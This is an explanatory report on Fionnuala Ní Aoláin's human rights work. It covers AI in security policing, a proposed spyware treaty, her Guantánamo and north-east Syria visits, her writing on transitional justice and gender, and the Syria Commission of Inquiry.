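Security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) and data such as travel records, criminal records and social media posts to predict who might commit an offence or where one might happen. Ní Aoláin argues that a prediction alone should never count as reasonable suspicion, the usual legal threshold for a search or arrest, because it is only a probability. A police officer's suspicion is also a judgement of probability, so this argument is weaker than her objection that AI systems are opaque. A suspect can challenge an officer's reasons in court, but may have no way to find out why a system flagged them.

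She wanted the European Union to remove the national security exclusion from its draft AI Act. She made a similar demand of the Council of Europe over its draft convention on AI, which she wanted to cover national defence as well. She also called for a moratorium on live facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition in public places until the authorities could show that it was accurate, non-discriminatory and compatible with privacy law.

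The most detailed proposal in the report concerns spyware, software that secretly gives its operator access to someone's phone or computer. The best-known example is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, which repressive governments used against journalists, lawyers and activists. Existing controls are weak. The UN's business principles are voluntary, victims rarely know enough to sue, and states designed export licensing for conventional weapons. Ní Aoláin drafted commitments for a treaty, which each state would have to put into domestic law within two years of signing:

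- Companies could sell only spyware that collects the types of data its operator selects and leaves the target's contacts alone unless the operator chooses them. It must also keep a permanent, uneditable log of its use.
- Before selling, a company would have to investigate the buyer and likely users, and prove that there was no tangible risk of their breaking human rights law. A buyer's promise would not be enough.
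- Companies could not sell to agencies of states outside the treaty.
- Likely victims could sue the company in its home courts and obtain compensation.

The log is the cleverest part because it would identify the manufacturer and the customer, so a judge could order its disclosure and find out what the operator had done. The "no tangible risk" test is much harder to apply. Read literally, it would rule out most sales, since few governments could satisfy it, which would come close to the permanent ban that Ní Aoláin does not exclude. A company could also move to a country that had not signed.

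States have not taken up the treaty. Britain and France launched a separate initiative, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024, and more than twenty states have since backed its code of practice on commercial hacking tools. The code, published in April 2025, addresses some of the same issues, including oversight and export controls, but it is voluntary soft law and victims cannot sue under it.

### Guantánamo

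The United States opened its prison at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, in January 2002 and has held about 780 men there. No UN rapporteur had visited, because the UN insists on private interviews with prisoners and the US government would not allow them. Scheinin (2007), in *Press Release, May 29, 2007*, refused to make an exception for the United States, saying it would give the wrong message to the world.

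In March 2022 Ní Aoláin published a follow-up to a 2010 UN study of secret detention, condemning the "abject failure to implement the recommendations" (quoted in Fordham Law News, 2023). The US government then invited her to discuss a visit, and this time it accepted the UN's terms. According to McBrien's *UN Special Rapporteur Releases Guantánamo Report* (2023), the mission ran from 6 February to 6 May 2023. She spent part of February at the prison, where 34 men remained, and the other months conducting interviews elsewhere.

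She saw the current camps and several disused ones, and spoke privately with detainees, including the "high-value" ones whom the government considers most important. She also interviewed guards, officials, defence lawyers, former detainees, and survivors and relatives of victims of the September 11 attacks. Worthington (2023), in *After First Ever Guantánamo Visit, U.N. Rapporteur Finds Dehumanized, Traumatized Men*, quotes Ní Aoláin's 23-page report at length. Worthington campaigns for the prison's closure, but quotes her praise for the US government as well as her criticism.

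She found that physical conditions had improved greatly, and every detainee she met agreed. Food, sleeping quarters, recreation and communal prayer met international standards for most detainees. But staff still addressed the men by number, shackled them whenever they moved and watched them almost constantly. Detainees and their lawyers could not see the camp rules without a court order, and even guards complained that colleagues applied the rules inconsistently.

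Basic medical care was adequate, but detainees received no rehabilitation for torture. The doctors worked for the Defense Department, and many detainees did not trust them because earlier medical staff had taken part in abuse. Some men could now call their families monthly instead of quarterly. High-value detainees had only delayed video messages, which made normal conversation impossible. The government had allowed just one in-person family visit, when Majid Khan's father and sister attended his sentencing.

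Ní Aoláin and the United States disagreed more fundamentally about the grounds for detaining the men. The United States says it may hold enemy fighters until its conflict with al-Qaeda ends. She replied that such detention requires proof that each man is still a serious threat, and that the burden of proof grows with time, much as she had argued about derogations. When she published her report in June, 30 men remained. Nineteen had never been charged, and officials had cleared 16 for release. She concluded that conditions as a whole amounted to cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment and might also meet the legal definition of torture.

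Her report also covers the rights of the September 11 victims. She called the attacks a crime against humanity and found that victims' compensation and medical benefits were not fully secure in the long term. But she argued that the American use of torture was the greatest obstacle to justice for them. UNifeed's *UN / GUANTANAMO BAY* (2023) records her calling the use of torture "a betrayal of the rights of the victims".

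Michèle Taylor, the US ambassador to the Human Rights Council, responded to Ní Aoláin's findings on Guantánamo in one page. Arab News' *First UN investigator at US detention center at Guantanamo says detainees face* (2023) quotes Taylor as writing that Ní Aoláin's findings were "solely her own" and that the United States disagreed with many of the factual and legal claims. Taylor said detainees cooked and lived communally and had specialised medical care, full access to lawyers and regular contact with their families. The government promised to consider the recommendations and pointed out that the Biden administration had already transferred ten men.

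According to an analysis in Just Security, which Ní Aoláin helps to edit, nearly all of Taylor's claims about conditions were misleading. The journal is hardly neutral here, but the US reply did not address her specific findings, such as the prison's lack of torture rehabilitation. Those findings do not depend only on detainees' accounts, since military staff themselves described problems with family calls.

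Later events support her view of what torture did to the victims' hopes of a trial. Twenty-five years after the September 11 attacks, the victims' families are still waiting for one. In October 2026 a military judge threw out the last disputed confession in the case (Rosenberg, 2026, *All Four Defendants’ Confessions Are Now Suppressed in the 9/11 Case*). A guilty plea might have avoided the dispute over confessions, but the Pentagon had revoked its agreement with three of the men, and the Supreme Court backed that decision the same month (Brest, 2026, *Supreme Court backs Pentagon throwing out alleged 9/11 plotters' plea deal*).

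The prison held 15 men in July 2026 (Crawford, 2026, *Guantánamo’s “legal black hole” remains US headache*), half as many as when Ní Aoláin published her findings. The CIA tortured one of them, Abu Zubaydah, whose case remains unresolved. He had a review hearing in September 2026, after 20 years at Guantánamo without charge (Finley, 2026, *Man accused of ties to bin Laden and tortured after 9/11*). Even if the board approves his transfer, finding a country to take him and completing the process will take years.

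Ní Aoláin found that most former Guantánamo detainees lacked the means for a decent life, such as identity papers, health care or housing. Some had gone straight into secret detention in the countries that received them. Responsible Statecraft's *UN report calls on U.S. government to close Guantanamo Bay* (2023) quotes her finding that a few wished to return to Guantánamo.

### The camps and prisons of north-east Syria

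In July 2023 Ní Aoláin spent six days in north-east Syria, where the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) held people they suspected of links to Islamic State, along with their families. The Syrian government had invited her, and the SDF let her into most of the sites. She put the number of detainees at more than 70,000, most of them children. Over 65,000 lived in two closed camps, Al-Hol and Al-Roj, and about 10,000 men were in prisons. No woman or girl in the camps had been before a court.

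She was the first human rights expert to enter Gweiran prison, a modern high-security building also known as Panorama. Staff told her that at least half the prisoners had tuberculosis and that the prison had no treatment programme. The men she saw looked emaciated, but she could not interview them or meet the 700 boys reportedly inside. She also could not enter the Al-Hol annex, which held foreign women and their children. Her findings of torture and coercive interrogation there rely partly on interviews she conducted in other countries with people who had left.

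In the camps, guards took adolescent boys from their mothers and sent them to prisons or "rehabilitation" centres. She thought this might amount to an international crime, and asked whether the whole detention system met the threshold for crimes against humanity. She held the SDF primarily responsible, but warned that foreign governments could share responsibility if they paid for the system or sent agents to question detainees. In her view, the only lawful solution was for countries to take back their nationals and prosecute those they had evidence against.

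Britain had already taken a different course with Shamima Begum, who left London at 15 to join Islamic State and later ended up in a camp. The government removed her citizenship in 2019. Ní Aoláin, who considers stripping citizenship an extreme measure, intervened in the case at the UK Supreme Court. In February 2021 the judges unanimously ruled that the government did not have to let Begum return to fight her appeal. Begum later lost the appeal and has taken her case to the European Court of Human Rights.

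### Which of her recommendations did states adopt?

Ní Aoláin said in October 2023 that UN experts had sent governments nearly 100 letters with detailed advice on security laws and related measures, but that governments had followed little of it.

Her views fared better where aid agencies and charities were pressing for the same change. In December 2022 the Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions, and two years later extended the exemption indefinitely for the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda. FATF revised its standard on charities in late 2023 to stress that controls must be proportionate to the actual risk. Ní Aoláin had worked on both issues, but she credited the aid exemption to civil society advocacy and to evidence gathered by human rights and humanitarian groups. Her clearest individual achievement was gaining access to Guantánamo,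 since she negotiated the visit and it set a precedent for her successors.

European governments kept the AI exemptions she had opposed. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt their national security work. The EU did restrict police use of live facial recognition in public places, which was part of what she wanted, but police may still use it for some purposes, including preventing a foreseeable terrorist attack.

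She had also supported a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Governments agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

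## What has she argued about justice and gender after conflict, and what is she doing on Syria?

Transitional justice refers to the ways a society deals with past mass violence or repression. Lawyers developed it mainly from the experience of countries that had just left dictatorship, such as Argentina after 1983. Ní Aoláin thinks it is poorly suited to cases where the state responsible for abuses was a democracy all along. She also thinks trials and peace settlements overlook much of what war does to women.

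### Democracies with a violent past

Ní Aoláin developed the first argument with Colm Campbell, a colleague at Ulster's Transitional Justice Institute. In *The Paradox of Transition in Conflicted Democracies*, Campbell and Ni Aolain (2005) distinguish the move from war to peace from the move from illiberal to democratic government, which earlier writers had often treated as one change. South Africa made both moves in the 1990s. Northern Ireland made only the first, because the United Kingdom was broadly democratic throughout the conflict. The article calls such a state a "conflicted democracy", meaning one that holds elections and has working courts but has also been through prolonged political violence and has a record of serious, systematic rights violations.

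Such a state finds it hard to admit past abuses because it has no old regime to blame. Argentina's elected government could gain credit by exposing the generals' crimes. After the Good Friday Agreement, the United Kingdom still had the same parliament, army and courts. Any finding that soldiers had killed people unlawfully, and that prosecutors and judges had let them, would count against institutions still operating. Campbell, in *The Spectre Returns*, adds that a liberal democracy defines itself partly by its commitment to the rule of law, which a record of systematic violations contradicts.

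*Justice Discourses in Transition*, an article Ní Aoláin wrote with Campbell and Christine Bell, examines the difficulty of reforming the law during a transition from conflict while relying on it to carry out the reform. In Northern Ireland, people who distrusted the courts because of the emergency years had to go to those courts to get an inquest.

Britain's record since 1998 mostly fits the theory. It accepted reforms for the future fairly readily, including the replacement of the Royal Ulster Constabulary with a new police service in 2001, but it never set up a truth commission for the whole conflict. It did admit responsibility for Bloody Sunday, when paratroopers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Derry in January 1972. After a twelve-year inquiry, David Cameron apologised in 2010 and called the killings unjustifiable. He also said that Bloody Sunday was not the defining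 story of the army's service in Northern Ireland, which suggests that a democracy can admit wrongdoing more easily when it treats it as an exception rather than part of a pattern.

*Human rights activism and transitional justice advocacy in Northern Ireland* (Bryson and McEvoy, 2023) reviews the official efforts since 1998 and describes a "tilt towards impunity". In September 2023, Parliament passed an act that offered conditional immunity from prosecution and closed down most inquests and civil claims about the conflict. Northern Ireland's courts ruled in 2024 that the immunity breached human rights law, and a new government introduced replacement legislation in October 2025.

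Some scholars doubt that transitional justice has much to offer a settled democracy, which already has courts and a commitment to human rights. Northern Ireland does little to support their view, because the European Court found in 2001 that the ordinary system had failed to investigate the Loughgall and McKerr deaths properly. A better objection is that new democracies often hide their past too. Spain passed an amnesty two years after Franco died and had no truth commission. Britain also had reasons for silence that had little to do with its self-image, such as protecting informers, and former paramilitaries had secrets to keep as well. The paradox explains part of Britain's reluctance, but probably not most of it.

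### Harms that the law did not name

Ní Aoláin published two articles in 2000 on sexual violence in the Holocaust, using survivors' testimonies from Yad Vashem, the Holocaust archive and museum in Jerusalem. She argued that the law had no name for some of what the women described.

Ní Aoláin's first example is the separation of mothers from their children. Many survivors described it as a physical assault on themselves. She classed it as a sexual harm because it attacked a woman through the child she had borne. It also had a military and political purpose, since breaking up families helped to destroy the Jews as a people. She called her second example "sexual erasure". When women arrived at the camps, guards made them undress and had their body hair shaved in front of jeering men. Men had to strip too, but the women understood the treatment as a sexual attack, and Ní Aoláin thinks the guards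 meant it as one.

The post-war trials and treaties dealt with little of this. By her account, the medical experiments, including mass sterilisation, were the only specifically gendered violation the Nuremberg trials examined. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 prohibited rape as an attack on a woman's honour, but left it off the list of "grave breaches", the crimes every state must prosecute. When diplomats revised the law in 1977, they discussed pregnant women and mothers of small children at length but hardly mentioned sexual violence. The statutes of the Yugoslav and Rwandan tribunals made rape a crime against humanity in the 1990s. Ní Aoláin welcomed that, but feared that lawyers would now ask only whether an act was on the list.

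She expected other feminists to object that her argument about forced separation reduced women to mothers. She answered that the law should respond to the harm victims actually suffer, even where unequal social roles make it worse. That is a good reason to punish forced separation but a weaker one for calling it sexual, and the label leaves out fathers. Her argument about stripping and shaving is more convincing because the sexual element was plain to everyone present.

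Courts have since recognised some injuries that the older law left out. In 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, of crimes that included forced marriage and forced pregnancy.

Ní Aoláin later widened the argument beyond sexual harm. In *Political Violence and Gender* (2006) she wrote that societies emerging from conflict usually treat violence against women as irrelevant to accountability or outside its scope. Her article *Exploring a Feminist Theory of Harm* (2009) criticises international criminal law for concentrating on physical injury. She argues that the harms that persist longest for women are often economic, communal or private. They include lost income and housing, the collapse of the networks of relatives and neighbours women depend on, and violence at home.

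Northern Ireland shows why private violence is hard to separate from political violence. In some republican districts, women with violent husbands hesitated to call the police because their neighbours regarded the police as the enemy and soldiers might come with them. Some husbands also had guns at home because they were paramilitaries or members of the security forces. Official counts of the conflict's victims would not include women abused by their husbands.

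*Beyond Sexual Violence in Transitional Justice*, an article on displaced women in Colombia, makes a substantial criticism of this line of work. It argues that feminists often complain that the field concentrates on sexual violence but have described few other gendered injuries. It then describes one, the political insecurity of a women's organisation in Cartagena whose members had fled their homes. The criticism applies to the broad categories in Ní Aoláin's 2009 article, which would be of little use to a prosecutor. It is less fair to her Holocaust research, which described particular acts and explained what each did to the women. Other researchers have used her work in the way the critics want. *Recognition of gendered experiences of harm at the Extraordinary Chambers* (Sankey 2016), a study of the tribunal for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia, cites her book with Haynes and Cahn.

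### *On the Frontlines*

*On the Frontlines* (Ní Aoláin, Cahn and Haynes, 2011) is Ní Aoláin's fullest statement of what should change after a war. It draws on cases including the former Yugoslavia, Afghanistan, Colombia and Northern Ireland. Ní Aoláin, Cahn and Haynes conclude that international efforts to help women after conflict have had too little success, partly because they rely on simple measures, such as bringing women into politics, without changing the surrounding culture.

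*On the Frontlines* disputes the assumption that a war ends for women when it ends for men. A ceasefire is usually an agreement between male combatants, and it may do nothing about violence at home or the loss of a house. Peace can even make some women worse off, because they may take jobs during a war that were closed to them before, and employers tend to dismiss them first afterwards. The main exception, according to the book, is the temporary economy around foreign peacekeepers and aid workers, who pay women to cook, clean, do office work and provide sex.

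Ní Aoláin and her co-authors propose "gender centrality" in place of the UN's usual approach, gender mainstreaming. Mainstreaming means checking every policy for its effects on women and men, but officials often do this after they have settled the main design. Under gender centrality, planners would consult local women first and design the policy around what they learn.

Disarmament programmes, which pay and train former fighters to return to civilian life, show the difference. In Sierra Leone, officials at first generally required each applicant to hand in a weapon. That excluded many women and girls whom armed groups had abducted and used as cooks, porters or "wives". An official who mainstreams gender might add a women's quota to such a programme, whereas planners who began with the women would have dropped the weapon test, because many people in armed groups had no weapon to hand in.

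The book applies the same reasoning to security, peacekeeping, courts and constitutions. Security should include safety from a violent partner as well as from a militia, and legal reform should cover economic and social rights along with voting and fair trials. Bond's review, quoted in the *War Time* blog post *On the Frontlines* (2011), praised this attention to social and economic needs. Bond also thought the authors had resisted the habit of treating women only as victims. A year later, in *Advancing Feminist Positioning in the Field of Transitional Justice*, Ní Aoláin similarly warned that a narrow idea of equal treatment distracts from the material and political conditions in which women live.

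The book explains what has failed better than what would work. Afghanistan's 2004 constitution reserved 68 seats in the lower house of parliament for women, but women lost those seats when the Taliban returned in 2021. This supports the authors' doubts about relying on reserved seats, but deeper social change did not survive the Taliban's return either. Foreign officials also have little idea how to change a culture, and people may resent them for trying. The authors add that gender equality is correlated with stable government and helps prevent further conflict. The correlation is real, but peace and prosperity also make equality easier to achieve, so it does not show how much a more equal peace process would reduce the risk of another war.

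### Reparations

International law normally aims to restore victims to their position before the violation. This does little for a woman who was poor, had no right to inherit land and lived with a violent husband before soldiers raped her. In a 2015 article, Ní Aoláin, Catherine O'Rourke and Aisling Swaine called for "transforming" reparations, which would also change the conditions that exposed women to violence. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a similar view in 2009, in a case about murdered women in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. The UN Secretary-General adopted the same aim in his 2014 guidance on reparations for wartime sexual violence.

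Ní Aoláin led an expert review on the International Criminal Court's first case for the court's Trust Fund for Victims. In 2012 the court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting and using child soldiers. Witnesses had described the rape of girls in his militia, but the prosecutor had not charged him with sexual violence, so the appeal judges decided in 2015 that he was not liable for reparations for it. The Trust Fund could still help those victims through its assistance programme, which does not require a conviction. Ní Aoláin and Anne Dutton studied that programme in a 2019 article.

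Transformative reparations are difficult to carry out. A court can order a convicted man to pay for the harm he caused, but he cannot reform land law, and Lubanga had no money to pay. Governments can change laws and fund services, but they may present ordinary development spending as reparations, leaving victims without any recognition of what happened to them.

### Which women?

The UN's "women, peace and security" agenda began with Security Council resolution 1325 in October 2000. It calls for women to take part in peace negotiations and for protection from sexual violence in war. Ní Aoláin (2017), in *Rethinking the Women, Peace and Security Agenda through the Lens of Resistance*, argued that the agenda ignores women who exercise political power by resisting.

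In *Race, Gender, and Ordinary Peace* (2025), her most recent revision, she and the Ulster political scientist Claire Wright ask which women the agenda reaches. Between July and December 2021 they interviewed eleven Colombian women online, all with long experience of community or political organising. Six identified as black and five as mixed-race, though these five also spoke of their African ancestry or dark skin.

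Colombia's 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas has a good reputation for including women, but the interviewees said the negotiators at first left out representatives of ethnic groups. They also said the committee monitoring the agreement had no black women until activists demanded places. One interviewee objected to mixed-race women speaking for her about things they had never experienced.

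Only one of the eleven mentioned the UN agenda, and only in passing. They talked instead about Colombian laws they could use, especially the 1993 law on black communities and the 2011 victims' law. Colombia had no national plan for carrying out resolution 1325 at the time, and Ní Aoláin and Wright think this largely explains why the agenda hardly came up. They contrast the agenda with the UN treaty on discrimination against women, which has changed national law in several countries.

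The article also questions the agenda's focus on rape by combatants. Repeated Security Council resolutions on the subject encouraged governments to see women mainly as victims who needed protection. The resolutions also contained little about race, although slavery and colonial rule had shaped who suffered sexual violence in Colombia and which victims received attention.

Wright and Ní Aoláin use the term "everyday peace" for the small ways people make life possible again. In the port of Buenaventura, neighbours used to share food through connecting back patios. Armed groups made this dangerous, and builders closed off the backs of new houses to keep the groups out. Women have since tried to revive the custom. Counting the women at a negotiating table would miss this work.

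The eleven experienced activists interviewed cannot speak for the 4.7 million Colombians whom the census counts as black, Afro-descendant or from related communities. Ní Aoláin and Wright acknowledge that other Colombian organisations have used the UN agenda in their campaigns, partly because foreign funders favour it. Still, the interviews expose a gap in *On the Frontlines*, because planners who put "women" at the centre can easily end up consulting the educated and well connected. In the 2025 article, Ní Aoláin and Wright ask planners to start with the history of a place and its most marginalised women, and to put the agenda into national law so that those women can use it.

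### The Commission of Inquiry on Syria

Ní Aoláin joined the UN Commission of Inquiry on Syria in 2025, the year after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. The Human Rights Council created the commission in 2011, with the Brazilian political scientist Paulo Sérgio Pinheiro as its first chair. Ní Aoláin and her fellow commissioner Monia Ammar are unpaid and investigate violations by every side.

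Assad's government kept the commission out of the country, so for years it relied on interviews with refugees, remote calls, documents and satellite images. It reports a violation when it has reasonable grounds to believe one occurred, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The new government lets the commission in. Ní Aoláin and other members spent ten days in Syria before reporting to the Council in March 2026, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin Reported to the UN Human Rights Council*. The commission recommended accountability for abuses, reform of the security forces and more contact with affected communities. Ní Aoláin said survivors "deserve justice, compensation, and guarantees of non-recurrence".

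The worst recent violence includes the killings in Sweida, a southern province where most people are Druze, a religious minority. Fighting between Druze and Bedouin groups broke out there in July 2025, and government forces intervened. The commission put the death toll at more than 1,700. Sectarian killings had already spread across the coast and western Syria that spring, and in January 2026 the government fought the Kurdish-led SDF in the north-east. In September 2026, Ammar told the Council that many hundreds of people were still missing, according to UN News' *Syria’s transition hinges on justice for all, UN Human Rights Council hears*.

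At the same session, the commission credited the government with establishing a legislature and a constitutional court. It also raised reported deaths in detention, arrests of activists and threats against women, especially campaigners. It welcomed the authorities' cooperation but judged that they had held too few trials.

The Syrian government has generally promised to cooperate with the commission. When the commission reported on the coastal killings in August 2025, the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, thanked it and said its findings matched those of Syria's own inquiry. The government also set up an inquiry into Sweida. This is a great improvement on Assad's refusals, but victims have little reason to trust a state investigating its own forces until it convicts commanders.

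Israel sent troops into southern Syria when Assad fell in December 2024. In September 2026, the commission described their presence as increasingly entrenched, with raids, patrols and searches that had driven people from their homes. Israeli forces had detained 49 people inside Syria, including two children, and were holding some of them incommunicado. Ní Aoláin said she was "deeply alarmed" by violations that "may amount to war crimes". Israel says its troops are there to keep hostile armed groups away from its border and to protect the Druze, and that the 1974 agreement separating the two armies collapsed with Assad's government. These arguments for having troops in Syria do not justify holding anyone incommunicado.

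In the north-east, the commission is investigating reports that detainees were among those killed in the January fighting. It again called for the immediate closure of Al-Roj, one of the two camps for families with alleged Islamic State links that Ní Aoláin visited in 2023. More than 2,000 people still lived there, mostly women and children. Over 100 foreign children were still detained across the region, some since 2019. The commission wants all foreign nationals' home countries to take them back.

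Earlier in 2026, American forces moved most of the men from Syria to Iraq. They transferred more than 5,700 men and boys, reportedly of over 60 nationalities, including Syrian. The United States said it wanted to prevent a mass escape, which was a real danger while the SDF, which ran the prisons, was losing territory. The commission called the operation a "mass forcible transfer" and expressed deep concern. Iraqi courts can impose the death penalty for terrorism offences, and many of the men had already spent years in prison without a trial.
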